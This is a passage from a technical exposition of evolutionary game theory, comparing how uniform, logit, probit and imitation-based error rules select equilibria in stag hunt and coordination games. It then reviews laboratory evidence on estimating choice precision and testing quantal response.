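|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.3 | 0.2 | A |
| Logit | 2.4 | 1.4 | A |
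| Probit | 1.78 | 2.13 | B |

With logit errors, the routes with the lowest resistance, and so the most likely when noise is small, are those in which buyers err. Their resistances are 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and 0.2 × 7 = 1.4. Large losses raise resistance much more under probit choice, so 80% of buyers losing 3 each has a lower resistance than 20% losing 7 each. If only buyers erred, the probit resistances would be 0.8 × 9/4 = 1.8 and 0.2 × 49/4 = 2.45. The lowest possible resistances are slightly smaller, because sellers also begin to err once the buyers have nearly reached the sellers' threshold and a seller loses very little by erring.

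Staudigl proves that logit errors always select the risk-dominant equilibrium in large populations of this kind. Uniform mistakes do so if the two populations are equally large. With 100 buyers and 50 sellers, for instance, 15 mistaken sellers would end the A convention, but it would take 20 mistaken buyers to end B, so uniform mistakes would select B. For equally large populations, probit errors select the risk-dominant equilibrium if the two roles have the same payoff scale. Here the scales differ, because the sellers' deviation losses add up to 30 and the buyers' to 10.

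The logit result also depends on large populations. With one buyer and one seller who revise one at a time, a single error can end either convention, because the other player's best reply completes the move. The smallest payoff loss from an error is 6 at B and 3 at A, so under logit the pair spends most of its time at B as noise vanishes, whereas large populations select A. Uniform mistakes select neither convention here, since one mistake is enough to leave either.

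This pair illustrates the limitation that Alós-Ferrer and Netzer identified for games without an exact potential. If we divided the seller's payoffs by 3, the game would have an exact potential with its maximum at A. The smallest loss from an error would then be 3 at A and 2 at B, and logit revision would select A.

### Three or more actions

With more than two actions, a convention can end in several ways, and the error rule affects which of them is most likely. Sandholm and Staudigl (2016), in *Large deviations and stochastic stability in the small noise double limit*, analyse a family of games that includes the following one:

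| Own action | Against First | Against Second | Against Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Third | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Each action is the best reply to itself. In this game, the path between conventions with the lowest logit cost has players switch directly to the new action, one after another. The loss from an error starts at the amount in the table below and falls linearly to zero as more players switch, so the logit cost is half the initial loss times the share of players who must switch.

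| Change of convention | Share that must switch (uniform cost) | Loss from the first error | Logit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to Second | 0.54 | 7 | 1.88 |
| First to Third | 0.50 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Second to First | 0.46 | 6 | 1.38 |
| Second to Third | 0.55 | 6 | 1.64 |
| Third to First | 0.50 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Third to Second | 0.45 | 5 | 1.14 |

For each of the three conventions, we choose one exit from each of the other two so that following the exits always leads to that convention, and we add up the exits' resistances. The convention's total is the smallest sum that any such choice gives. The convention with the lowest total is stochastically stable.

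| Destination | Cheapest exits | Uniform total | Logit total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Third to Second, Second to First | 0.92 | 2.52 |
| Second | First to Third, Third to Second | 0.95 | 2.39 |
| Third | Second to First, First to Third | 0.96 | 2.63 |

Uniform mistakes select First and logit errors select Second. The totals for First and Second both include the move from Third to Second, so the result depends on whether it is easier to leave First for Third or Second for First. Leaving First requires more errors, 50% of the population instead of 46%, but each error loses less payoff. Third's presence therefore leads logit errors to select Second, even though neither rule selects Third. Without Third, both rules would select First, which is payoff-dominant and also risk-dominant against Second alone.

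The two rules disagree across a range of games. Sandholm and Staudigl vary the payoff that Second earns against First, and the rules select different conventions whenever that payoff is between −1.4 and 1.

The main difficulty in larger games is finding the lowest-cost path, since players could make several kinds of error along the way. Hwang and Rey-Bellet simplify this problem for games with Michihiro Kandori and Rafael Rob's marginal bandwagon property, which means that an action's advantage over any alternative is greatest against an opponent who also plays that action. If such a game also has a mixed equilibrium for every subset of its actions, then in a large population the lowest-cost way to leave a convention under logit choice is to repeat a single kind of error. We can therefore calculate the cost of switching directly to each alternative, as in the table above, and take the smallest.

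This gives the most likely way out of a convention, but the most likely path to a particular other convention can be more complicated. Sandholm and Staudigl show that under logit choice, that path sometimes passes through states in which players use all three actions. In the same class of games, the direct route is always the most likely under uniform mistakes.

The error rule can also change which convention replaces the current one. In Hwang and Rey-Bellet's technology game, suppose everyone uses technology 1 and earns 10. A lone user of technology 2 would earn 2, and a lone user of technology 3 would earn −2. Two users of technology 2 earn 7 each when matched, and two users of technology 3 earn 20 each. For a direct replacement of technology 1, 47% of users must switch to technology 2 by mistake, or 40% to technology 3, so technology 3 is the likelier replacement when mistakes are uniform.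 Under logit choice, an error is less likely the more payoff it loses. The payoff lost through these errors, averaged over the whole population, is 1.88 for technology 2 and 2.4 for technology 3, so logit players are more likely to move to technology 2.

### Who revises, and when

The earlier calculations for a single population assumed that one player revises at a time. If all hunters instead revise simultaneously in every period, using the logit rule against the previous period's choices, an error lasts only one period. A hunter who errs early therefore doesn't keep playing Hare and reduce the payoff loss from later errors. To end the Stag convention, 40% of hunters must err in the same period, losing 2 each. The required loss per player in the population doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 for leaving Stag and from 0.9 to 1.8 for leaving Hare. Leaving Stag still requires the smaller loss, so Hare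 is still selected, but far more slowly.

If each hunter independently has some chance of revising in each period, the population can still move one player at a time. That path still has the lowest resistance, so the resistances are again 0.4 and 0.9. In general games, changing who can revise together may change the selected state as well as the speed. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer therefore characterise the stochastically stable states of logit revision for any pattern of revision opportunities.

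Players may also revise more often when they play one action than when they play the other. Blume shows that a fixed difference of this kind has no effect on selection as noise vanishes. At a given precision, however, it can matter. If Hare players revise r times as often as Stag players, each step towards Stag becomes r times as likely relative to a step back. The long-run odds of all Stag against all Hare are then

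rᴺ · exp(−λN/2).

The two conventions are equally common when r = exp(λ/2), which is 2.7 at λ = 2 and 12 at λ = 5. A population of moderately precise players could therefore spend most of its time at Stag simply because Hare players reconsider more often.

### Noisy imitation

The rules so far are all noisy versions of best response. Players may instead imitate each other, which replicator dynamics can also describe, and in a finite population noisy imitation need not select the same equilibrium as noisy best response. In Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson's 1997 model, players who are dissatisfied with their payoff copy someone else. Because payoffs include random shocks, a player sometimes abandons the better action. Binmore and Samuelson found that such a population selects the risk-dominant equilibrium under some conditions and the payoff-dominant one under others.

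A simple version for the stag hunt shows how this happens. Suppose one randomly chosen hunter at a time considers whether to change. A hunter with average payoff π is dissatisfied with probability 1 − π/5, and then copies another hunter chosen at random. Very rarely, a hunter switches without copying anyone, so that neither action disappears forever. Hare players are dissatisfied 40% of the time and Stag players with probability 1 − x. In a large population, Stag's share therefore changes at the rate

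dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5x − 3)/5,

which is the replicator equation at one fifth of the speed. If we change the rule to 1 − π/6, so that only a payoff of 6 would satisfy a hunter completely, we again get the replicator equation, only slower. Over short periods, the two large populations follow the same path. But a hundred hunters behave very differently in the long run:

| | Dissatisfied with probability 1 − π/5 | Dissatisfied with probability 1 − π/6 |
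|---|---|---|
| Hare player dissatisfied | 40% | 50% |
| Stag player dissatisfied, at 5% Stag | 95% | 96% |
| Stag player dissatisfied, at 95% Stag | 5% | 21% |
| Long-run odds between all Stag and all Hare | 160 to 1 for Stag | 400 to 1 for Hare |

The replicator path depends on the difference between the two probabilities of dissatisfaction, while the long-run odds depend on their ratio. As with logit choice, we find the odds by multiplying the ratios of the probabilities of a step in each direction. The chances of meeting someone to copy cancel out over the whole path, leaving only the ratios of the probabilities of dissatisfaction.

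When hunters are completely satisfied with a payoff of 5, they hardly ever look for an alternative in a mostly-Stag population. At 95% Stag, a Hare player is eight times as likely to be dissatisfied as a Stag player, while at 5% Stag, a Stag player is only 2.4 times as likely to be dissatisfied as a Hare player. This difference favors Stag enough to outweigh Hare's larger basin. If hunters need a payoff of 6 to be completely satisfied, Stag players keep looking for alternatives even when nearly everyone plays Stag, and Hare's larger basin decides the outcome.

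Logit choice cannot produce this effect, because the odds of choosing one action over another depend only on the difference between their payoffs. Adding the same amount to every payoff changes nothing under logit choice, but it can make imitators more satisfied with one convention than with the other. We therefore can't predict from the replicator equation alone which equilibrium a noisy, imitating population reaches in the long run, because we also need to know how often people reconsider at each level of payoff.

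The order of limits also matters more under imitation. For noisy best response in two-action games, Sandholm proves that the selected state is the same whether noise vanishes before or after the population becomes large. Binmore and Samuelson show that this can fail for imitation in hawk–dove games, where each player's best action is the opposite of the other's. If the rate of experimentation is small but fixed, a very large population stays near the mixed equilibrium. If instead the population size is fixed and the rate of experimentation goes to zero, chance eventually eliminates one action, which then stays absent for a very long time because nobody is left to copy. Sandholm, in *Revision Protocols, Orders of Limits, and Stochastic Stability*, considers imitation with committed agents, who always play the same action and so keep it available for others to copy.

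## Allowing for players who differ in noise, information or attitude to risk

In most of the models so far, every player has the same precision, knows the population state accurately and cares only about average payoffs. Real populations include beginners and experts, as well as cautious people and risk-takers, and modelling them all as one average player can give the wrong prediction.

Suppose half the hunters have λ = 0.5 and the other half have λ = 5, so that the average precision is 2.75. Under logit dynamics, the stable equilibria and the boundary between their basins are:

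| Population | Mostly-Hare equilibrium | Boundary between basins | Mostly-Stag equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at λ = 0.5 | 34.7% Stag | none | none |
| Everyone at λ = 2.75 | 0.03% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Half at 0.5, half at 5 | 11.5% | 64.7% | 81.2% |

The average precision predicts the boundary well but greatly understates how mixed the two conventions are. At the mostly-Stag equilibrium, the precise hunters choose Stag 99.5% of the time and the imprecise ones 63%. The imprecise hunters could not sustain a Stag convention alone, because their precision is far below the critical value of 1.378.

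A few precise players can be enough to sustain a Stag majority. When just over 60% of hunters play Stag, a hunter who always chooses the better action plays Stag, and even the least precise hunter plays it at least half the time. If more than 20% of hunters always choose the better action, more than 60% of revising hunters choose Stag at that point, and Stag's share rises. A stable state with a Stag majority therefore exists, however imprecise the other hunters are.

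*Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2025) gives a similar example. Two players get 2.5 each for matching on the first action, 1 each for matching on the second, and nothing for a mismatch. If 55% of players have a noise level 1/λ of 0.55 and 45% have 0.01, the population can settle with 21% playing the first action, all of them noisy players. About a third of pairs then fail to match, even though only 8% of choices would be errors if everyone else played the second action.

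If all players had the same noise level, it would have to be at least 1 for a stable state in which each action has a share of at least 10%. The error rate would then be 27%, which Arigapudi and colleagues consider implausibly high. The contrast with unequal noise depends partly on their 10% cut-off. With a 5% cut-off, a common noise level of 0.28 would be enough, and the error rate would be under 3%. Some miscoordination can therefore last without unequal noise, but unequal noise allows much more of it at a moderate error rate.

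### Players who see only a few others

The main model of Arigapudi and colleagues replaces random choice with limited information. Each revising player observes k randomly chosen opponents and plays the best reply to that sample. In the stag hunt, Stag is the better reply if more than 60% of the sample plays it. When everyone has the same sample size, the response curve gives these boundaries:

| Sample size | Stag players needed in the sample | Share of Stag above which Stag takes over |
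|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | none: Hare takes over from any mixed state |
| 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 76.8% |
| Very large | more than 60% | 60% |

Small samples can thus help either action, depending on how the 60% threshold rounds. A population that starts at 55% Stag goes to all Hare under replicator dynamics but to all Stag if everyone observes three others. (Players who observe only one other simply copy that player, so every state is a rest point.)

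None of these populations settles at a mixed state. Arigapudi and colleagues prove that if all players have the same sample size, larger than one, there is at most one mixed rest point, and it is unstable. This agrees with replicator dynamics, under which mixed equilibria of coordination games are always unstable.

The result changes when sample sizes differ. Suppose 55% of hunters observe two others, 45% observe so many that they know the population state, and 1% of the population initially plays Hare. A hunter who observes two others sees at least one Hare player about 2% of the time, and chooses Hare whenever that happens. Since 55% of hunters choose this way, about 1.1% of revising players choose Hare, so Hare's share grows. As Hare spreads, more samples contain two Hare players, but the second has no added effect, so growth slows and stops when 18% of the population plays Hare. The well-informed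 hunters keep playing Stag because it still earns more.

This mixed state is stable, and the population reaches it whenever it starts with between 60% and 100% playing Stag. About 30% of pairs are mismatched in this state, and the average payoff is 3.89, compared with 5 when everyone plays Stag and 3 when everyone plays Hare.

The share of hunters with samples of two must lie between 50% and 62.5%. Below 50%, Hare cannot spread from a small share. Above 62.5%, Hare's share passes 40%, and then the well-informed hunters also switch and everyone ends up playing Hare. Arigapudi and colleagues give a range of 50% to 60% for this game, which is correct but slightly narrower than necessary.

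Differences in sample size can make the mixed rest point stable by changing the slope of the response curve there. Players who rely on samples never choose an action that nobody plays and always choose one that everybody plays, so the curve rises from 0 to 1 with an average slope of 1. If everyone has the same sample size, the slope has a single peak, and the mixed rest point is close enough to that peak for the slope there to exceed 1. With samples of three, the slope there is 1.5, so deviations grow. A combination of small and large samples can produce two peaks with a dip between them. In the example with different sample sizes, the slope at the mixed rest point is 0.9, so deviations die out.

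The general theorem assumes that players' samples are so small that seeing the risk-dominant action once makes a player choose it, and that at least some players observe more than one opponent. Greatly enlarging the samples of a suitable share of players then creates a stable mixed state. In the stag hunt, the initial samples can include at most two opponents.

Players with small samples earn less than the well-informed, but Arigapudi and colleagues offer two reasons why they might neither learn nor disappear. New participants, such as first-time house buyers, keep arriving with little experience, and people tend to overestimate how well a small sample represents a population.

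### Miscoordination from almost any start

In the stag hunt, the mixed state coexists with a stable Hare convention. In games with two roles, miscoordination can be the only stable outcome. Suppose members of the first population get 5 when both players choose A and 1 when both choose B, members of the second get 1 and 5, and both players get 0 when their actions differ. In each population, half the members observe one opponent and half observe five.

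Near the state where everyone plays B, a member of the first population switches to A after seeing it once, even in a sample of five, because one match with a payoff of 5 is worth more than four matches with a payoff of 1 each. The average sample size is three, so this population chooses A about three times as often as A occurs in the second. Members of the second population switch to A after seeing it once only if that is their whole sample, so they choose A half as often as it occurs in the first. The product of these two factors is 1.5, which exceeds 1, so A spreads. By the same argument, B spreads from a small share when nearly everyone plays A.

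Neither convention is stable, and 63% of the first population and 37% of the second end up playing A. More than half of all pairs are then mismatched, which is worse than if everyone tossed a coin. Arigapudi and colleagues prove that this kind of global convergence occurs only if the roles favour different equilibria and enough players observe only one opponent.

They suggest bargaining as an application, since buyers and sellers each prefer to settle on their own terms. They cite Larsen's 2021 finding that negotiations failed in about 35% of wholesale used-car auctions where the highest bid was below the reserve price. Larsen attributed only a small part of the inefficiency to incomplete information about preferences. The failure rate is consistent with stable miscoordination but doesn't show that differences in sample size caused the failures.

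### Combining small samples with logit errors

Players may have limited information and also choose imprecisely. In Osawa (2026), *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, each player observes k others, calculates the payoff each action would earn against that sample, and applies the logit rule to those payoffs. A sampling logit equilibrium is a state that this procedure leaves unchanged.

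With samples of two, a hunter sees two Stag players, one or none. The inferred advantage of Stag is 2, −0.5 or −3, respectively. At λ = 2, the hunter chooses Stag with probability 98.2%, 26.9% or 0.2%, so an equilibrium must satisfy

x = 0.982x² + 0.269 · 2x(1 − x) + 0.002(1 − x)².

The only solution between 0 and 1 is a Stag share of about 0.5%. With full information at the same precision, there would also be a stable equilibrium at a share of 97.8%.

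Osawa proves that a two-action coordination game with linear payoffs has a unique equilibrium at every precision if and only if seeing the risk-dominant action once in k observations makes it at least as good a reply as the other action. Hare needs a 40% share of the sample to be as good a reply, so the condition holds for samples of one or two but not three. When it holds, the population converges from every start to the unique equilibrium, which approaches the risk-dominant one as precision rises. The condition is nearly the same as the one under which Kreindler and Young found fast selection at any noise level, because Osawa's dynamic is the large-population version of their model with partial information.

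If the condition fails, three equilibria exist at high enough precision. With samples of three, a mostly-Stag equilibrium appears only when λ exceeds about 2.7, almost twice the critical precision with full information. Compared with full information, samples of three enlarge the Stag basin when hunters are very precise but make Stag harder to sustain when they are less precise. Even when almost everyone plays Stag, a hunter occasionally draws a sample with one Hare player. This reduces the inferred advantage of Stag from 2 to 0.33, and a moderately precise hunter then often chooses Hare.

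### Two distortions in large samples

Osawa shows that when samples are large, sampling error acts like a change in payoffs. The equilibrium is then approximately the logit equilibrium of a "virtual game" in which each action's payoff has two additional terms.

The variance premium comes from the shape of the logit rule. Suppose 80% of the population plays Stag and λ = 2. A fully informed hunter sees an advantage of 1 for Stag and chooses it 88.1% of the time. A hunter who observes 100 others infers the correct advantage on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. An inferred advantage of 1.2 raises the probability of Stag by 3.6 percentage points, but one of 0.8 lowers it by 4.9 points, so the average probability across samples falls to about 87.4%.

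The logit rule gives each action a weight that rises exponentially with its payoff, so overestimating a payoff adds more weight than underestimating it by the same amount removes. Estimation errors therefore make players more likely to choose actions whose relative payoffs are harder to estimate. In a two-action game with linear payoffs, the errors always raise the probability of choosing the action that currently has the lower payoff.

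Acting on a limited sample moves the boundary between basins further in favour of the risk-dominant action. For large samples of size k and exact best replies, Osawa's limit puts the boundary in the stag hunt at about 0.6 + 0.124/√k. Samples of 100 therefore raise it from 60% to 61.2%, about as much as logit errors do at λ = 7.4 with full information.

The curvature premium arises only when payoffs are nonlinear. In an earlier example, one action always pays 1 and the other pays 3.5x², where x is the share of players choosing it. At an even split, the second action pays 0.875. A player who puts the share from a sample of five into the formula expects 1.05 on average, so the second action looks better than the first although it is worse. This happens because overestimates of x raise x² by more than equal underestimates lower it. Osawa notes that the distortion depends on how players infer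 payoffs and that another estimation method could remove it.

The virtual game is an accurate approximation only if the sample size is large compared with λ². More precise players react to smaller differences, so they need larger samples for sampling error to be only a minor correction. At λ = 10, Osawa suggests samples in the hundreds as a starting point. The approximation is therefore of little use for studying the strong effects of samples of two or three.

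### Risk-seeking players and the stag hunt

Even players who know the population state and make no errors can disagree about which action is better, because Stag is a gamble on the opponent's choice. Mohammadi and colleagues model this with the entropic risk measure. Write r for a player's attitude to risk. The player values an uncertain payoff at

(1/r) · ln(average of exp(r × payoff)).

For small r, this is approximately the mean plus r/2 times the variance. Players are therefore risk-seeking when r is positive and risk-averse when it is negative, while r = 0 gives the ordinary average. The parameter r determines which action players value more, and precision determines how reliably they choose it, so r still has an effect when precision becomes infinite.

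Hare pays 3 for certain, so its value is always 3. Stag is worth more than that when the share x of Stag players exceeds

x* = (exp(3r) − 1) / (exp(5r) − 1).

Without errors, x* is also the boundary between the basins.

| Risk attitude r | Value of a coin toss between 5 and 0 | Indifference point x* | Selected by uniform mistakes | Selected by logit errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.90 | 71% | Hare | Hare |
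| 0 | 2.50 | 60% | Hare | Hare |
| 0.2 | 3.10 | 48% | Stag | Hare |
| 0.3 | 3.36 | 42% | Stag | Stag |

The last two columns show the stochastically stable state in a large population. Uniform mistakes select the action with the larger basin of attraction, so the selected action changes where x* equals one half. There, a hunter is indifferent between a hare and an even chance of a stag. This condition gives exp(5r) − 2exp(3r) + 1 = 0, whose positive solution is r = 0.164.

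Under logit errors, Stag is selected if its value, averaged over all x from 0 to 1, exceeds 3. Working out the integral gives the threshold

5/(1 − exp(−5r)) − 1/r = 3,

or r = 0.246. Logit players need to be more risk-seeking because error costs still favour Hare. When everyone plays the same action, there is no uncertainty, so a lone deviator loses 3 at all Hare and only 2 at all Stag whatever r is. Like λ, r depends on the payoff scale, so halving every payoff would double both thresholds.

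Mohammadi and colleagues prove that symmetric two-action games have such a threshold whenever one action is payoff-dominant and the other has the better worst case. Sufficiently risk-seeking players select the payoff-dominant action, and sufficiently risk-averse players select the safer one. For example, if a hare were worth 2 instead of 3, Stag would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, but players making uniform mistakes would still select Hare for r below −0.164. If one action is both payoff-dominant and safest, players select it at every r.

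### When attitudes to risk differ

In *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026) divide a population into two groups that have the same payoffs but different attitudes to risk. Players from both groups meet at random and make uniform mistakes. The long-run outcome can be a polarised state in which each group plays a different action.

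Suppose 30% of hunters are risk-seeking with r = 1 and 70% are risk-averse with r = −0.5. The risk-seekers prefer Stag once 13% of the whole population plays it, but the risk-averse hunters need 85%. If all the risk-seekers and none of the others play Stag, its share is 30%, so nobody wants to switch.

This state is also easier to enter than to leave:

| Change | Share of the population that must err |
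|---|---|
| All Hare to polarised | 13% |
| Polarised to all Hare | 17% |
| All Stag to polarised | 15% |
| Polarised to all Stag | 55% |

The polarised state is therefore the only stochastically stable one. In general, let the risk-seeking group have share p and indifference point τ₁, and let the other group have indifference point τ₂. The polarised state is selected in large populations if

2τ₁ < p < 2τ₂ − 1.

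In the example, the range is 26% to 69%. A suitable p exists only if the two indifference points differ by more than one half, so small differences in attitude aren't enough.

When 30% of players choose Stag, the average payoff is 2.55, the lowest it can be and less than if everyone played Hare. Given their own attitudes to risk, all players would prefer that everyone played Stag, but no one gains by switching alone.

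A planner who can change some players' attitudes to risk could use this result to move a population to Stag. If all hunters are initially risk-neutral, the planner must make more than 20% of them risk-seeking, with r above about 0.33, and Stag is then selected. Making fewer hunters more strongly risk-seeking does not lead to Stag and can lower the average payoff. For example, if 10% of hunters have r = 2 and the rest remain risk-neutral, the polarised state is selected and the average payoff falls from 3 to 2.75.

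Adding risk-seeking newcomers is less effective than changing existing players, because the original players all remain. The newcomers must number more than 25% of the original population. These thresholds are for uniform mistakes and don't measure how long selection takes. They could differ under logit errors, as they do when everyone has the same attitude to risk.

### When more careful reasoning lowers efficiency

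Players can also differ in which situations they distinguish. *The structure of interaction and modes of reasoning can shape the evolution* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Zucchiatti, 2025) studies a stag hunt in which players also choose a location. In each period, everyone interacts either locally, with others at the same location, or globally, with the whole population. Fine reasoners can choose different actions for the two cases. Coarse reasoners know how often each case occurs but must use the same action in both.

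This difference is separate from precision, because both types choose a best reply with the same probability and otherwise pick a strategy at random. A coarse reasoner who never made a mistake would still play one action everywhere, and a fine reasoner could tell the two cases apart even with a high error rate.

In the main numerical example, two Stag players get 5 each and two Hare players get 4 each. When a Stag player meets a Hare player, the Stag player gets 1 and the Hare player gets 3. The losses from deviating alone are the same as in the running example, so Stag is again the better choice only when more than 60% of players choose it.

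If interactions are mostly global, the two types live in separate locations in the long run. Coarse reasoners always play Hare. Fine reasoners play Stag among themselves and Hare in global interactions, so the average payoff rises with their share of the population.

If interactions are mostly local, everyone gathers in one location and plays Stag there. Play in global interactions then depends on the number of fine reasoners. When they make up less than 40% of the population, more than 60% are coarse reasoners playing Stag, so Stag is also the best global reply. When there are enough fine reasoners, they can coordinate on Hare in global interactions. The coarse reasoners keep playing Stag because switching would lower their local payoffs too much, so the two types fail to coordinate when they meet globally.

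The average payoffs in these long-run states are:

| Share of fine reasoners | 20% of periods local | 80% of periods local |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.06 | 5.00 |
| 60% | 4.12 | 4.64 |
| 90% | 4.18 | 4.73 |

Bilancini and colleagues prove which states are selected for the shares of 30% and 90%, and for 60% when few periods are local. For the remaining case, they rely on simulations with 100 players and a 10% mistake rate, in which the change occurs at a share of about 50%.

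The loss is largest soon after the change, when both types are common and mismatches are frequent. As the share of fine reasoners rises further, mismatches become rarer and the average payoff partly recovers. It cannot return to 5, because even a population almost entirely of fine reasoners plays Hare in global interactions. The remaining coarse reasoners do worst. When 90% of players are fine reasoners, a coarse reasoner averages 1.40 in a global period and a fine reasoner averages 3.90.

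## Estimating precision and testing predictions on people

We have to use observed choices to estimate how precise players are and how their errors depend on payoffs, because theory alone determines neither. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which people play for money.

### Estimating λ from choices

Suppose we observe hunters who know how the rest of the population last played. In 100 decisions, 80% of the others had played Stag, so Stag's advantage was 1, and the hunters chose Stag 75 times. In another 100 decisions, only 20% had played Stag, so Hare's advantage was 2, and they chose Hare 95 times.

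Maximum likelihood estimation finds the λ that makes these choices most probable. Under the logit rule, a hunter picks the better action with probability p₁ = 1/(1 + exp(−λ)) when its advantage is 1, and p₂ = 1/(1 + exp(−2λ)) when its advantage is 2. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the probability of the data is

75 ln p₁ + 25 ln(1 − p₁) + 95 ln p₂ + 5 ln(1 − p₂).

Setting its derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

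(75 − 100p₁) + 2(95 − 100p₂) = 0,

whose solution is λ = 1.31. At this precision, the expected numbers of errors are 21 and 7, compared with 25 and 5 in the data.

The standard error of the estimated precision is one over the square root of the sum, across decisions, of p(1 − p) times the squared payoff advantage. Here it is 0.15, so a 95% confidence interval runs from 1.00 to 1.61. The interval contains the critical precision of 1.378, so 200 decisions are too few to determine whether these hunters could sustain a Stag convention. If the estimate stayed the same, excluding 1.378 would take about 3,500 decisions. Even that figure assumes the decisions are independent, but repeated choices by one person are usually correlated.

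Researchers who know only the overall frequencies can estimate λ by assuming that the population is in a logit equilibrium. If 90% play Stag, for example, the equilibrium condition gives λ = 1.46. But if 55% play Stag, no value of λ reproduces the data, and two opposite explanations fit almost equally well: completely random choice, which predicts 50%, and infinitely precise choice, which allows the mixed equilibrium at 60%.

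### Why an estimate may not carry over to another game

Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, estimated a noise level 1/λ of 7.4 cents, with a standard error of 0.5, which gives λ = 0.135 for payoffs in cents. If the stag hunt paid 5, 3 and 0 cents, players with this λ would choose Stag 40% of the time even when everyone else played Hare. If it paid 5, 3 and 0 dollars instead, λ would be 13.5 for payoffs in dollars, and a player whose population all played Stag would choose Hare about once in 500 billion choices.

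That second prediction is not credible. Larger stakes do seem to reduce noise. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2004), in *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium*, cite an experiment in which people were less likely to give up money by rejecting low offers when the sum to be divided rose from $20 to $400. But this supports only the direction of the effect, while a constant λ implies a specific size.

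Experience also changes precision, so an estimate from early periods can overstate later noise. If people all follow the logit rule but with different precisions, their combined choices do not follow it for any single λ. An estimate is therefore most useful for predicting behaviour in games with similar stakes, procedures and participants. Goeree and Holt left two computerised sessions out of their estimate because the procedures differed from those of the games they wanted to predict.

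### Can quantal response fit any behaviour?

Payoff disturbances that are not independent and identically distributed can produce Stag shares that logit choice rules out. Suppose 55% of hunters play Stag, which gives Hare a payoff advantage of 0.25. Everyone perceives Hare's payoff correctly, but each hunter overestimates Stag's payoff by 1 with probability 55% and underestimates it by 1.22 otherwise, so the average error is zero. Hunters who overestimate Stag choose it and the rest choose Hare, so the share playing Stag stays at 55%.

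The disturbances can even have the same distribution for both actions if they are correlated. For example, Hare's disturbance could be uniform on an interval of length 2.22, and Stag's could be Hare's plus 1, minus 2.22 if the sum is beyond the end of the interval. Both disturbances are then uniform on the same interval, but Stag's is larger by 1 in 55% of cases and smaller by 1.22 in the rest.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) prove in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that constructions of both kinds work in every finite game, for any behaviour that gives each action positive probability. A good fit in a single game is therefore uninformative without further restrictions on the disturbances, no matter how often people play the game.

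Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, respond by restricting the choice rule directly. Every action must have positive probability, and probabilities must change continuously with payoffs. An action's probability must rise when its payoff rises, and an action with a higher payoff must be more likely than one with a lower payoff. This last condition is enough to exclude the 55% state. Many disturbances that are not independent and identically distributed still satisfy the condition. With two actions, for example, normal disturbances with mean zero satisfy it regardless of their variances and correlation.

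Haile and colleagues suggest another solution, which is to assume that the distribution of disturbances stays the same across several related games with different payoffs. Quantal response then makes predictions that data can contradict. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) applied such a test to matching pennies games, in which one player wants to match and the other to mismatch. The pooled data contradicted quantal response equilibrium, but the choices of more than half of the individual subjects were consistent with quantal response.

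Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, also allowed for unknown attitudes to risk. In their matching pennies experiment, the test rejected quantal response for 30% of participants, compared with 70% under the usual assumptions. The test also strongly rejected the logit formula. Small and extremely large errors were more common than under a logistic distribution, and moderate errors were rarer. Participants also tended to choose the action at the top of the screen.

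If coordination games produce the same pattern, logit estimates understate how often people make errors that greatly reduce their payoffs. Long-run predictions and waiting times would be especially sensitive to this, since they depend on rare errors.

### Stag hunts with the same best replies

In *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (2001), Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck compared three games that differ only in how much a player loses by making the wrong choice. In each, the payoff-dominant action pays 45 if the opponent also chooses it and 0 otherwise. Players faced random opponents from a group of eight for 75 periods.

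| | Large incentive | Medium incentive | Small incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other action, against the payoff-dominant one | 35 | 40 | 42 |
| Other action, against itself | 40 | 20 | 12 |
| Advantage of the payoff-dominant action | 50x − 40 | 25x − 20 | 15x − 12 |
| Logit equilibrium share at λ = 0.1 | 2% | 17% | 33% |

In all three games, the payoff-dominant action is better only if more than 80% play it, so the other action is strongly risk-dominant. The last row shows the share playing the payoff-dominant action in logit equilibrium.

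Players with larger incentives responded more strongly to their opponents' past choices, settled faster and reached the inefficient equilibrium more often. Uniform mistakes cannot explain these differences, because best replies and error rates would be the same in all three games. Logit choice explains both the stronger response and the lower share of the payoff-dominant action. Replicator dynamics explains only the difference in speed, because all three games have the same basins of attraction.

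Other evidence is less favourable to selection by noise. In *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, experienced subjects coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium although it was not risk-dominant. Inexperienced groups coordinated by adapting to one another, and the network's structure did not affect their chance of reaching the payoff-dominant equilibrium. The subjects' reactions to deviations from an established equilibrium also cast doubt on the idea that noise favours the risk-dominant one. These results support none of the three models, at least for experienced players, who seem to choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium deliberately.

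### Are costly errors rarer?

Researchers need to observe individual deviations from best reply to compare error rules directly. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, observed them in an experiment on networks. Participants chose the best reply to their neighbours' previous actions in 96% of decisions, and they deviated less often when deviating would reduce their payoff more. This favours logit errors over uniform ones. But deviation rates also varied between people and with the payoffs they had recently received, in ways that suggest trial and error, and the simple logit rule includes neither effect.

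Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, studied the same question with 240 participants in Hong Kong, who played in twelve sessions of 20 people for 200 periods. Each session had two groups with different preferences, and everyone interacted with everyone else. In the first of three versions of the game, 11 players earned 57 for matching on action a and 43 for matching on b. The other 9 earned 33 for matching on a and 67 for matching on b. It was a strict equilibrium for everyone to choose a, for everyone to choose b, or for each group to choose its favourite action.

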